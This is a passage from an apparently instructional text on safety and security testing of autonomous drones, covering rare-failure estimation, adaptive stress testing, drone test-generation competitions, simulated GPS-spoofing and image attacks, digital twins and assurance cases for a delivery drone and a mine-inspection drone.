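Suppose that low sun makes up 1% of the drone's operation, but the team uses it for half of 1,000 tests. There are 10 collisions in the 500 low-sun runs and one in the other 500. The raw rate is 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%. The corrected rate is:

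0.01 × 10/500 + 0.99 × 1/500 = 0.00218

The expected collision rate in service is about 0.22%, a fifth of the raw figure. In these tests, the drone is ten times as likely to collide in low sun as in other light, but low sun would account for less than a tenth of its collisions in service. Banning flights in low sun would only reduce the rate from 0.22% to 0.20%.

The corrected figure is very uncertain because most of it comes from a single collision. One collision in 500 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%. To improve the overall estimate, the team should put most of its additional runs into ordinary light, even though nearly all of them will pass.

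The shares also need checking. If winter deliveries raised the share of low sun from 1% to 10%, the corrected rate would rise to 0.38% with no change to the drone. Fixed shares don't apply to an attacker, who can choose to act only when the sun is low.

Importance sampling extends this correction to quantities that vary continuously, such as wind speed. The engineers deliberately draw dangerous values more often, then give each collision a weight:

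weight = probability in real operation / probability in the tests

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs. In the example, each low-sun collision has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the other has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weights add up to 2.18, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives 0.00218 again.

It is difficult to choose which encounters to draw more often. If the engineers almost never test a condition that is common in service, a single collision there gets a huge weight and changes the estimate greatly. If they never test it, the estimate leaves out its collisions, and weighting can't correct for that. Katz and colleagues mention the cross-entropy method, which runs several rounds of simulation and, after each one, shifts the draws towards the encounters that came closest to failure.

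Some newer methods both estimate the probability of failure and find individual failures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes one such method, and engineers can pick the most likely failure from those it finds.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a search can almost always produce a collision by making something absurd happen, such as an oncoming car swerving at the last moment. Finding a failure therefore isn't always informative, so their method looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

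For a drone descending towards a garden, it would work like this:

1. The engineers list the disturbances that can occur at each moment, such as gusts, blurred images and processing delays, and give each a probability.
2. A search program chooses the disturbances for the first moment, and the simulator calculates how the drone responds.
3. The program chooses again at each following moment until the drone crashes or lands.
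4. The run gets a score. Unlikely disturbances lower it, and ending without a crash lowers it a great deal.
5. The program uses the scores to make better choices in the next run, by reinforcement learning, and repeats this many times.

The penalty for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the crash with the best score is the most likely one found. Suppose one crash needs a gust with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three blurred frames in a row, each with an independent probability of 1 in 20. The three blurred frames have a combined probability of 1 in 8,000, so the crash caused by the gust would get the better score.

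Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X while the FAA was developing it, using encounters between two and three aircraft. The simulator was too complicated for the search to control every part directly, so the search chose seeds instead, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020). A seed is a number that determines which random values a simulator produces, so the search could steer the whole encounter without access to the simulator's internals. The team reported the near mid-air collisions it found to the ACAS X developers.

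A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for likely events that make one fail but not the other. Before releasing a software update like the one behind the MK30 crashes of December 2024, a team could use it to search for conditions in which the new software shuts down in the air and the old software doesn't. The search would find such a fault only if the simulator included whatever caused the lidar errors.

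The crash rate includes every sequence that ends in a crash, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. If the most likely crash has a probability of one in a million, but a thousand other crash sequences each have a probability of one in two million, the total is about one in 2,000. The ranking also depends on the probabilities the engineers supplied in step 1. If they underestimated the chance of blurred frames, the most realistic crash could rank too low.

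### The drone test-generation competitions

Since 2024, researchers have competed to write programs that find dangerous tests for PX4's obstacle avoidance. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues explain in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (2024) that the organisers wanted to attract software testers to a field with too little research. The 2025 competition received five entries across two venues, according to Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025).

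Each program receives a flight route and may place boxes inside a 70 by 40 m area. It can try 200 layouts in the full simulator under the 2024 rules, or 100 under the later ones. The organisers then simulate up to 20 of its tests for each route, three times each. A run earns 5 points if the drone comes within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points if it comes within 1 m, and 1 point if it comes within 1.5 m. The score for a test is:

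10 × average points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)

A two-minute flight that earns 5 points scores 25 with one box and 6.25 with two. The scoring favours simple failures because they are easier for an engineer to understand. The rankings also reward variety, so a program can't rank highly by submitting the same arrangement of boxes 20 times.

According to slides published by Tessolve (2025), evaluating 1,000 layouts takes about 100 hours in the full simulator, 1.5 hours in a simple path simulator and 65 seconds with a neural network. The pseudo-random generator that ranked first in 2025 used the simple simulator to screen its tests. Shrinah and colleagues replaced the simple simulator with a neural network, called a surrogate, that predicts how close the drone will come to a box.

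The surrogate was trained on one straight flight past two boxes. For a new route, the program picks the straight stretch with the most room around it, then shifts and rotates it to match the training flight. It generates random obstacle layouts and keeps those for which the surrogate predicts the smallest clearance. It then swaps in new layouts that add variety, as long as their predicted clearance is below 1.5 m. Only the layouts that remain are run in the full simulator.

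They also recalculated the results of all three competitions and ran their own method under the same rules. The table shows the average number of critical simulated tests over the three repeats.

| Rules | Highest-ranked entrant | Its critical tests | Critical tests from the surrogate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | WOGAN-UAV | 30 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| 2025 | Pseudo-random generator | 24 of 57 | 58 of 60 |
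| 2026 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 58 of 60 |

The surrogate method would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026. The comparison is somewhat biased in its favour, because its limit of 100 or 200 simulations excludes the 2,716 used to produce its training and validation data. By Tessolve's figures, those 2,716 simulations would take around 270 hours.

The high counts in the last column are also partly to be expected, because the drone had already come within 1.5 m when the program first simulated these tests. The repeats mainly check whether that happens again. Under the 2024 rules, seven of the 60 tests were no longer critical on average.

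The surrogate's typical error was 0.5 m on flights like those it was trained on, but 1.35 m and 1.46 m on two of the competition routes, about as large as the 1.5 m threshold. Those routes cross the box area more than once, while the training flights crossed it only once. Any team that screens tests with a surrogate should therefore use the full simulator to confirm the tests it predicts are dangerous, and accept that the surrogate has wrongly discarded other dangerous tests.

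Under the 2026 rules, the method had the most varied box layouts on every route but ranked only third or fourth for variety in the resulting flight paths. Boxes of many shapes and positions can all make a drone swerve in much the same way. The delivery team could make the same mistake by testing 50 kinds of garden furniture that all make the drone stop and hover.

These competitions provide good evidence about search methods but very little about cables, because a box several metres wide doesn't test whether a network can detect something thinner than a pixel.

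### Situation coverage

A search can use all its runs on one weakness and never test the drone in the dark. Situation coverage helps prevent this by recording which combinations of conditions the tests have included.

*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) describes tests of a simulated drone that surveys a mine. The tests vary five conditions with two values each: whether the drone must turn a corner, whether an obstacle blocks its path, whether a waypoint lies near a wall, whether the lights are on, and whether a person is present. That gives 2⁵ = 32 situations, each with a cell in a grid. The software picks a situation at random, marks its cell and flies the simulated drone. It logs a violation if the drone hits something or fails to slow down near a person. When the tests stop, the software calculates the share of situations covered.

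In total darkness, the drone turned a corner but then hit a bar. Proma and colleagues also planted three faults to see whether the tests would reveal them. One delayed the detection of people by three seconds, and the drone failed to slow down in time. Another produced a false collision warning every 20 seconds, after which the drone hit a wall. The third made the software count waypoints as reached while the drone was still too far away, and the drone went off course and crashed. The tests revealed all three faults. The researchers conclude that the method can detect small faults, though three is a small sample.

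The share of situations that the tests cover depends on which conditions the team lists. A full description of the mine, including dust, moisture, airflow and wall materials, would produce thousands of combinations, and a team can reach 100% by leaving out the difficult ones. The team should also divide by the number of possible situations, because dividing by the number the software generated could give 100% after a handful of tests.

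A marked cell may also represent only one flight. Suppose the delivery team uses three cable thicknesses, three backgrounds, three kinds of light, two directions of travel and two wind levels, giving 108 situations. One successful run in each would fill the grid but provide almost no evidence that the failure rate is below one in 50. To support that limit separately for each situation, the team would need 149 clean runs per situation, or about 16,000 in all. These would take about 13 hours on the laptop from the earlier example, so a small grid is practical, but each extra condition with two values doubles the time.

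### When a more accurate network causes more collisions

Some methods search for detection errors without simulating a collision. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) used a language model to search for scenes in which an aircraft detector fails. The language model chose the time of day, cloud, background, season and weather from lists that allow 1,440 combinations. An image generator produced each scene, and the software added a moving aircraft from recorded tracks. A statistical model estimated where failures were likely and sometimes overrode the language model's choice. These overrides helped find failures faster than random ones did.

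This is an easy way to get ideas for tests, but the scenes can be odd, since the lists allow snow in summer. A detector that fails on a strange synthetic picture might work well on a real one. A missed aircraft in one scene also doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the effect of an error depends on when it happens.

In an example with invented figures, the delivery team compares two networks on 1,000 images of cables. At 3 m/s, the drone must detect a cable from at least 4.7 m away.

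| Distance to the cable | Images | Network A detects | Network B detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.7 m, too late to stop | 800 | 792 | 680 |
| 4.7 m or more, in time to stop | 200 | 100 | 190 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **892** | **870** |

Network A is more accurate overall. But if each of the 200 more distant images shows a different cable at the drone's last chance to stop, the drone hits 100 cables with network A and 10 with network B. Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference because most of the test images were taken too close for detection to help.

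Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, built this idea into training. They calculated how much a missed detection raises the risk of a collision at each point in an encounter:

importance = risk if the aircraft is missed − risk if it is detected

The importance is low when a collision is unavoidable, because detecting the aircraft can't prevent it. The importance is highest when there is just enough time left to avoid the aircraft.

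The direction of an error can matter too. In a simpler experiment, a network estimated a pendulum's lean from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to keep the pendulum upright. If the pendulum leans to the right and the network overestimates the lean, the controller still pushes it back. If an equally large error in the other direction makes the pendulum appear upright, the controller does nothing and the pendulum may fall. Ordinary training usually penalises both errors equally. With an added penalty for risk, the pendulum stayed within the allowed lean for an average of 492 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 234 without it.

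For aircraft, the researchers trained a detector on 10,000 simulated images with the other aircraft placed evenly across the view. They then tried adding a risk penalty to the training, generating more images of the important moments, and doing both. They tested each version on 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near mid-air collision if the drone had done nothing. The extra images alone cut near mid-air collisions by 33%, and both changes together cut them by 37%. The penalty alone helped only slightly, so most of the benefit came from choosing better training images.

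The 37% compares detectors and isn't a collision rate, because all the encounters were dangerous and the aircraft flew in straight lines. After the camera detected the other aircraft, the simulated drone also got its position and speed by interrogating it electronically, which wouldn't work with a glider that has no transponder. Corso and colleagues left false alarms out of the risk calculation, reasoning that they affect efficiency but not collision risk. That is hard to accept for a delivery drone near the ground, which can hit a cable during a needless descent. They also say that their method doesn't guarantee safety and that the resulting detectors need further testing.

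*Safety-Aware Perception for Autonomous Collision Avoidance in Dynamic Environments* (Bena, Zhao and Nguyen, 2023) later applied a similar idea during flight, using a drone whose only obstacle sensor has a narrow view. The software scores each known obstacle by its collision risk, increases the uncertainty in an obstacle's position the longer it is out of sight, and turns the drone to face the direction with the most risk. The drone succeeded in 88% to 96% of simulated missions, and a real palm-sized drone avoided two fixed obstacles. This could help the delivery drone avoid cables that have left the camera's view, but only if it has already detected them.

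The delivery team could use risk-driven training by collecting more images of cables about 4.7 m to 6 m away, where a detection still leaves time to stop. It would then need to test the retrained network on a fresh random sample of gardens, because images chosen for their danger would give a biased collision rate unless reweighted. It should count false alarms in the same runs, since a network trained to react to every faint line at 5 m may also react to twigs and shadows.

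## Testing attacks in simulation

The collision rates in the previous section depend on how often the drone meets each condition by chance. An attacker can choose the condition and change plans after a failed attempt. A team therefore has to test attacks separately, starting from its threat model instead of a survey of gardens.

### Testing one attack step by step

For the imagined delivery drone, a test of false satellite positions could go like this:

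1. Take the threat from the ranked list.
2. Fix what the attacker knows and can reach. This attacker can transmit to the drone's satellite receiver and watch the drone from the ground, but can't read or change its software.
3. Choose the unsafe outcome, such as hitting a cable or passing within 1 m of one.
4. Simulate each descent twice, with and without the attack, keeping the garden, wind, light, parcel and software the same.
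5. Record any collision, the smallest true distance to an obstacle, the distance the drone calculated, and when the drone noticed the attack, if it did.
6. Let the attacker study the results and try again.

Step 2 matters because an attacker without limits can always crash the drone. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) limits the attacker in its tests on small research vehicles. The attacker is already inside the vehicle's network and can alter messages, but can't touch the sensors or the onboard computer. The attack must also run in real time on ordinary computing hardware. Tests like these measure the damage after a break-in, but not how hard the break-in would be.

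The unsafe outcome in step 3 depends on who is attacking. A thief may only need the drone to land gently in the wrong garden, and a test that counts only collisions would record that landing as a success for the drone.

Suppose the team simulates 200 descents in this way. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
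| Passed within 1 m of a cable without hitting it | 5 of 200 | 31 of 200 |
| Drone reported false positioning | 6 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Drone reported it early enough to stop | Not applicable | 90 of 200 |

Because the flights are matched, the team can compare them garden by garden. If the drone crashed both with and without the attack in two gardens, then 18 of the 20 gardens where it crashed under attack had no collision without it, and one garden had a collision only without the attack. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the same simulated flight can end differently when repeated. The team can check by repeating the flights without the attack and counting how many outcomes change.

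The 31 near misses are also useful, because a slightly stronger attack or a gust might turn some of them into collisions. The alarm came too late or not at all in 110 of the attacked flights, and it went off in 3% of ordinary ones. At four deliveries an hour, that is about one false alarm every eight hours. If the drone made an emergency landing each time, those landings could cause more accidents than the attacks.

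For step 6, the team can reuse the search methods from safety testing with one change. Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely disturbances, but an attacker doesn't care how rarely a disturbance occurs naturally. The search should drop that penalty for anything the attacker controls and apply the limits from step 2 instead. *White paper* (2026), which discusses moving civilian research into defence, similarly recommends keeping an existing search method and changing the kind of failure it looks for.

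### Fooling images and causing crashes

Researchers often score an attack on a neural network by the share of images it fools, but this can be a poor guide to the danger in flight. Suppose a pattern hides a cable in 90% of images. The drone descends at 3 m/s, its camera takes ten images a second, and the cable is large enough to detect from 8 m away. The drone has to detect the cable by the time it is 4.7 m away, which gives it about 11 images.

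If one detection is enough and the images are independent, the probability that the pattern hides the cable in all 11 images is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. The images in a real descent are similar, so the true probability could be much closer to 90%. A radar might also detect the cable, or the drone might already have it on its map.

An attack that works on only a minority of images can also be dangerous. Suppose the software reacts only after three detections in a row. An attack that hides the cable in every third image leaves at most two detections in a row, so the drone never reacts. A test on single images would still rank this attack well below the first one.

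A drone can also crash when all its images are correct. The planner may have accurate information about the obstacle and still steer into it because some other input is false.

### Position spoofing against a learned navigation system

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) demonstrated GPS spoofing in simulation against a drone flown by a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Ten times a second, the policy received a depth image and the distance and direction to the destination, then chose a speed and a turn. The attacker falsified only the drone's position, so the depth images stayed correct.

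The researchers first measured how far a false signal could move the PX4 autopilot's position estimate without setting off its check for inconsistent readings. In a Gazebo simulation, the estimate drifted by about 1 m per second, and the check did not reject the false readings.

They then applied that limit to attacks on the navigation policy in a second simulator, AirSim. An obstacle stood 100 m ahead of the drone, and the destination was 150 m ahead. They compared flights with and without the attack in two layouts, one with the destination directly behind the obstacle and one with the destination 30 m to the side. The attack caused a collision in both layouts.

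Jung and colleagues blame the policy's design. One network handles both avoiding obstacles and reaching the destination, and the position data enter near its output, where they can strongly influence the steering. A false position can therefore make the policy steer towards an obstacle that is visible in the depth image. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as too little training near obstacles.

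A separate safety filter that uses only the latest depth reading, like the one in *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, might have prevented these collisions. Anyone using a similar policy should repeat the test with such a filter switched on.

All the study's results are simulated, and it gives no success rate. The researchers tested the autopilot and the navigation policy separately because they had difficulty combining them, so they did not show that the attack could make the policy steer towards the obstacle without triggering the autopilot's check. The attacker also has to know the drone's true position precisely, from radar or by watching it, which the researchers call a fundamental limitation.

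They also tested an attacker who could set the position to any value and knew the policy's weights and its camera images. That attack also caused a collision, but the researchers consider it hard to carry out in practice, so the result is weaker evidence about a real drone than the result with the limited attacker.

At this drift rate, the delivery drone's position error could grow more over the same distance when it flies slowly. At 15 m/s, the drone covers 100 m in about 7 seconds, and its position estimate could drift by 7 m. At 3 m/s, it takes 33 seconds, and the drift could reach 33 m. Slowing down gives the drone more time to detect a wire but also gives this attacker more time to shift the position estimate. An attack test should therefore include slow descents and hovering, even if the drone performs best at low speed in ordinary safety tests.

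### Training a policy to resist false positions

Developers can try to make a policy less sensitive to false positions by training it on them. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) does this for a simulated drone flying among moving obstacles.

The researchers started with a policy trained against an opponent that interfered with its steering. They then trained it further in stages, falsifying its inputs by a larger amount each time. The network also predicts the score it will earn, and the training kept its prediction errors similar from one stage to the next so that it wouldn't lose what it had learned. This extra training took about 2.35 hours on one PC.

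The researchers tested the policy against two kinds of position spoofing that differed from the falsified inputs used in training. One added a constant error to the drone's position. The other gradually shifted the perceived position away from a nearby obstacle, so that the drone appeared to have more room than it did. The researchers measured the effect of this second attack with a simple difference:

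gap = smallest perceived clearance − smallest true clearance

If the drone's position data show it passing 6 m from an obstacle at its closest point when it actually passed at 4 m, the gap between the two distances is 2 m. The newly trained policy had the smallest gap at every traffic density, and several policies hardened by other methods had much larger gaps. The new policy also finished a typical mission in up to about 22% fewer steps than the best of those hardened policies.

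Under the constant error, the new policy completed 99% to 100% of its missions, compared with about 20% to 24% for the best of the other hardened policies. An ordinary, unhardened policy did better than those hardened policies but considerably worse than the new one. Training against one kind of attack can therefore make a drone perform worse under another, so a team should include the original, unhardened policy in its comparison.

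These results also come only from simulation, with 100 test flights per comparison. A mission counted as complete if the drone reached its destination within 500 steps, and Panda and colleagues warn against treating completion as a measure of collisions. The drone received the obstacles' positions by radio, so the study doesn't test learned perception.

A team should report the true clearance as well as the gap between perceived and true clearance. A drone that perceives 12 m of clearance but has 10 m has the same 2 m gap as one that perceives 2.5 m but has 0.5 m, yet the second is in far more danger.

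The policy could also have achieved a small gap without working out its true position. The simulated attack started only near an obstacle and built up gradually, so a drone that kept its distance or passed quickly gave it less time to grow. The researchers interpret the small gap as a more accurate picture of the risk, but the policy could also have become better at avoiding the places where the attack worked. The delivery drone has less freedom to keep its distance because it has to descend into the garden.

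The spoofing wasn't designed specifically to defeat the new policy, so an attacker who studied that policy might do better. The researchers also appear to have chosen which training stage to keep partly by comparing conflicts under spoofing. An attack designed after that choice would be a fairer test.

They also derived a bound on how much the policy's performance could fall under an unfamiliar attack. The bound is useful only if the attack produces prediction errors close to those in the last training stage. A team can check this condition for attacks it has tried, but an attacker has no reason to choose attacks that meet it.

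A related approach trains several policies and switches between them in flight. In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) found that no single hardened policy was best at every attack strength. Under an attack that required knowledge of the policy, switching increased the number of conflict-free flights by about 5% over one hardened policy and 10% over another. These tests were simulated too, with 100 flights each. If the true rates for two methods were 85 and 90 conflict-free flights in 100, a test of this size could easily rank them in the wrong order by chance.

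### Threat-oriented digital twinning

Each of these studies began with an attack its researchers already had in mind. A team also needs a way to turn its full list of threats into tests it can rerun after every update.

Threat-oriented digital twinning, a method from 2026, does this with a digital twin, which is a simulation built to behave like a particular system. The analyst studies the system's design and writes security requirements for its sensing, communications, software, physical controls and links with human operators. The analyst then uses STRIDE, the list of six threat types described earlier, to help find weaknesses in each area, and matches these to real attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Finally, the analyst simulates the attacks on the twin to see how the system's behaviour changes.

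For the delivery drone, one line of such an analysis might run as follows:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Spoofing of the satellite position |
| Requirement | The drone stops its descent if its position sources disagree by more than 2 m |
| Test | The false position drifts away from the true one at several speeds during a descent |
| Measurement | True clearance, and the time between the 2 m disagreement and the stop |

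After an update, the team can rerun the same test and compare the results. If the test fails, the table also shows which requirement the drone no longer meets. The method has no special way of finding threats that the analyst overlooks, so any threat missing from the list may go untested.

The method's proof-of-concept twin copied a ground vehicle, the light version of the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, rather than a drone with learned perception. It reproduced the vehicle's decision logic and general behaviour. A twin of this kind can show what a vehicle does after a false detection, but not whether a real object would cause its camera network to make one. The analysis also included Skyborg, a US Air Force programme for autonomous aircraft. The work covered military systems, used only unclassified information, and left testing by a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to future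 research.

*Advancing Security with Digital Twins* (2025) surveys the use of twins for security testing where testing a live system would be impractical or risky. In one proof of concept it describes, a twin helped to detect an attacker intercepting messages between two parts of a system. Detecting an intruder in a simulated network is easier to validate than detecting a disguised cable, because simulated messages can be identical to real ones.

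### What a failed attack is worth

If the team tries 3,000 attacks and none works, it can't use the 3/n rule to conclude that at most one attack in 1,000 will succeed. That rule assumes the tests are a random sample of what the drone will meet, and attackers don't pick their attacks at random.

Testing random markings can miss a backdoor. Suppose one particular marking, out of a million possible ones, makes a poisoned network ignore cables. A test of 3,000 random markings has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The test would correctly show that random markings rarely work, but whoever planted the backdoor knows which marking to use.

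The rule does work for a single attack that is kept the same in every test. If the team tries that attack in 3,000 randomly chosen gardens without a collision, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the attack works in at most about one garden in 1,000. But if the operator delivers to 50,000 gardens, the attack could still work in about 50 of them, and a thief needs to find only one.

A failed attack can also mean that the testers made a mistake. They should run the same attack against the drone with the defence switched off. If the attack fails there too, the testers can't credit the defence with stopping it, and the attack may not work in the simulator at all.

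The result is stronger evidence if the testers knew more than a real attacker probably would, including everything about the defence. For example, the PercepGuard defence missed nearly every FlyTrap attack once the researchers redesigned their pattern to evade it. Ideally, the testers also come from outside the team that built the defence.

The team should record how hard the testers tried and how close they came to succeeding. Suppose the best attack brought the drone to within 4 m of a cable after 100 attempts, 2 m after 1,000 and 1.2 m after 10,000. No attempt broke the 1 m limit, but another 10,000 might. If the smallest clearance had stayed at 4 m, the failed attacks would be more reassuring, though a different kind of attack might still work.

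Sometimes the drone's design makes much of the search unnecessary. Suppose the software ignores the satellite position during the last 10 m of a descent and steers using only depth readings. The team can check the code for any remaining use of the position, then feed in absurd positions during those 10 m and confirm that the drone's commands don't change. This is stronger evidence than thousands of failed attacks with realistic false positions. But it covers only those 10 m, and an attacker could still mislead the drone earlier in the flight.

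### Claims that attack tests can and can't support

After a careful set of tests, the team might put this claim in its assurance case:

*In simulation, with the software version tested, an attacker who could shift the satellite position by up to 1 m per second, but could not alter the software, did not bring the drone within 1 m of a cable in 3,000 randomly chosen inspected gardens. This holds for each of the three listed attacks, one of which was designed to evade the drone's position check.*

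A reviewer can check every part of this claim. It needs new tests if the software changes, if someone publishes a fourth attack, or if measurements show that a real transmitter can shift the position faster. It also depends on the simulator's credibility check, which must cover the satellite receiver and the position check as well as the drone's movement.

The same tests can't support this claim:

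*Fewer than one spoofing attack in 1,000 will make the drone hit a cable.*

To support a claim about how often attacks will succeed, the team would need to know which attacks people will attempt, how often and where. Nobody has that information, and it would change as soon as someone found a better attack. The claim that the drone is secure against spoofing is even harder to support, because it covers attackers with any equipment and any amount of time.

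The narrower claim is still useful because it can show that a cheap, known attack no longer works. That may be enough for a fenced test range with no public nearby. For deliveries over occupied gardens, the team would also need to argue that a successful attack is unlikely to hurt anybody.

### How simulated and physical attacks differ

A simulated attack can be easier to carry out than a real one. Jung and colleagues fed false positions into the software link between the simulated sensors and the autopilot, so they didn't have to get a radio signal to an antenna on a moving drone and compete with real satellite signals. Their attacker also knew exactly where the drone was. Simulation can also miss attacks that would work in reality, because a simulated sensor has only the weaknesses programmed into it.

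| Attack | Why simulation may make it look too easy | Why simulation may make it look too hard |
|---|---|---|
| False satellite position | False values go straight into the software | The real receiver may have faults that the simulated one lacks |
| Printed pattern or projected light | The aim and colours are perfect, and nothing moves in the wind | The simulated lens may have no glare or internal reflections |
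| Flood of radio messages | Every message arrives | The simulator's clock may wait for an overloaded computer to catch up |
| Interference with a motion sensor | The tester can choose any false reading | The simulated sensor may not respond to interference at all |

The third row can mislead even a careful team. If an attack slows the onboard computer and the simulator pauses until the computer catches up, the simulated drone still reacts in time. The team should test this attack with the real onboard computer and a simulator that runs in real time.

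Defences can look better in simulation too. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) describes a digital twin of a group of drones and ground vehicles, with a safety layer that is meant to work independently of the software coordinating them. The twin can test the safety layer's logic, such as which rules respond to a problem, but not its physical independence, because the layer and the coordination software run on the same computer. An attacker who took over that computer could disable both, so a team with a run-time monitor has to test the monitor's independence on the real hardware.

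The twin also generates its sensor data by adding noise to the vehicles' true positions. It can therefore test how the software combines detections, but not how accurate a detector is. An attack test built this way could assume that the camera misses the cable and show what happens next, but the team would need real images to find out whether an attacker could cause that miss.

If an attack succeeds in simulation, the team should fix any flaw in the drone's logic, even if it doubts that anyone could produce the false signal today. It can postpone an expensive change, such as adding a sensor, until a physical test shows that the signal is realistic. If the attack fails, the team should first check the last column of the table, because the simulator may not model the weakness that makes the attack possible.

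### Is simulation the only safe and lawful option?

Simulation is especially useful for tests that could make a drone crash. Testing a drone's defence by trying to steer it into a power line near people would be unsafe. Many countries also prohibit jamming satellite signals or transmitting false ones without permission, because the interference could affect nearby aircraft, ships and phones. In a simulator, a team can repeat these attacks thousands of times without endangering anyone or breaking the law.

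This is a reason to run such tests in simulation, but it doesn't make the results more accurate. It applies mainly to attacks on a complete drone in the open air. A team can test many of the parts physically without flying. For example, it can put the satellite receiver in a shielded room or feed it test signals through a cable, photograph a printed pattern from measured distances, and flood the onboard computer with messages on a bench.

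These measurements can then improve the simulation. Jung and colleagues measured their drift limit on a simulated autopilot, but a team could measure it on its real receiver and autopilot, and then simulate only the flight towards the obstacle. A test at a drift of 1 m per second would exaggerate the threat if the real equipment rejected anything faster than 0.3 m per second, and greatly understate it if the equipment accepted 3 m per second.

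*White paper* also argues for trials at specialised sites that can reproduce jamming and poor connections while perception and navigation software run together, so that developers can test in physically realistic conditions instead of simulated approximations. It recommends this for defence research, and a small delivery company may not have access to such a site. If it doesn't, its assurance case should list the missing physical test as an unanswered defeater and limit the first flights to places where a successful attack would do little harm.

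## Using a simulated case study to decide whether to fly

Once a team has an assurance case and a simulator, it can try them out together in a simulated case study before it risks an aircraft. The team picks one drone, one mission and one site, runs the planned tests in the simulator, and checks each claim in the assurance case against the results. The most useful finding is often a claim that no test addresses.

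A case study like this tests the assurance argument. It doesn't show that the product is safe, because the simulated drone is simpler than the real one and the team chose the conditions it flew in. But it can help justify the much smaller decision to fly the real drone at a site where a crash would hurt nobody.

### Bringing a drone out of a mine

*Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues) describes a drone that inspects side tunnels just after blasting, when people can't safely enter. A pilot flies it by radio from a safe area. If the link fails, nobody can fetch the drone, and landing on the spot would be dangerous because its lithium battery could overheat and ignite methane or coal dust. The drone therefore has to fly itself back to its starting point in the dark, without satellite positioning, while dust in its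 rotors may push it off course.

The researchers, from the University of York and the Oxford Robotics Institute, listed four hazards: flying too close to a person or moving object, flying into a wall or fixed object, losing control, and straying out of the inspection area. They concentrated on collisions with walls and fixed objects.

The drone's camera and infrared sensor face forward, so their views on the way in don't match their views on the way out. Extra sensors would add weight and shorten flights that already last 15 minutes at most. The first design therefore recorded every command from the pilot and, if the link failed, played back the opposite commands in reverse order. This return route is inefficient because the drone re-enters every side tunnel it has visited, but it has already flown the route once without hitting anything.

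Two obvious defeaters are that a rock may have fallen since the drone passed and that small errors add up. For example, a heading error of 2 degrees puts a drone 1.7 m off course after 50 m. The team responded with new requirements. Nobody may add or move objects during a flight. The drone must work out its position from reflective markers on the ceiling and from features of the tunnel, and it must steer around new obstacles. If it can't find a route, it must go to the nearest marker and hover, landing only if its permitted flying time runs out before the link returns.

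The researchers then described the control software in RoboSim, a notation that describes a robot's possible states and the transitions between them. They wrote code from this model and ran it in Gazebo. At first the simulated drone failed to reverse its commands because of a logic error, which they corrected in the model and then in the code. The drone also drifted, which gave them more reason to use the ceiling markers, and they updated the safety case to reflect this.

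### Why the mine simulation was weak evidence

Ryan and colleagues also asked how far the simulation could support the finished argument, and found problems with all five aspects they checked.

| Question | What they found | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Does it represent the mine? | The tunnels had the right shape, but the simulator didn't detect collisions with their walls or include drafts | A run with no recorded collision doesn't show that the drone avoided the walls |
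| Does it include the safety requirements? | The software didn't yet use the markers, avoid new obstacles or handle a blocked route | These requirements had no supporting evidence |
| Does it represent the drone? | It used a generic camera and left out sensor drift and computing delays | It can't support claims about visual obstacle avoidance or reaction time |
| Do repeated runs agree? | No | The team could check general behaviour, but not every path the drone might take |
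| Can the team trust the tools? | The simulation tools had no quality assurance records | The tools may not have done what the team configured them to do |

The missing wall collisions matter most because hitting a wall was the main hazard. The researchers concluded that simulation had helped with early design but might provide only limited assurance for a mature design.

The two faults found in the case study are still convincing. An engineer can confirm the logic error by reading the model. The drone drifted even though the simulation left out sensor drift, so a real drone in a dusty tunnel would probably drift more. A successful simulated return would have been much weaker evidence, because the simulation left out several of the things most likely to prevent one.

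Proma and colleagues later ran tests in a related York simulator and did record collisions with walls. They chose which faults to plant by applying standard guide words to the drone's functions. For example, they used "late" to identify a delay in detecting people and "unintended" to identify a false collision warning. A delivery team could use the same words to find gaps in its own tests.

### An argument that changes during the flight

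An assurance case written before a flight depends on assumptions that may stop being true during it. Khatiri and colleagues describe one response, dynamic safety cases, which use evidence from operation to update the confidence in each claim.

Ryan Conmy, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Stefanakos (2024), in *A Dynamic Assurance Framework for an Autonomous Survey Drone*, apply this idea to a highly configurable drone. They point out that with a fixed argument, designers often have to assume the worst case. If a processor is occasionally slow, for example, they must plan as if it always were, and much of its capacity goes unused. The paper's framework keeps updating its confidence figures and uses a dialectic argument, which includes objections as well as supporting evidence. In the main example, a battery monitor feeds into the assurance case, and the argument shows which claims are weakened if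 confidence in the battery falls short.

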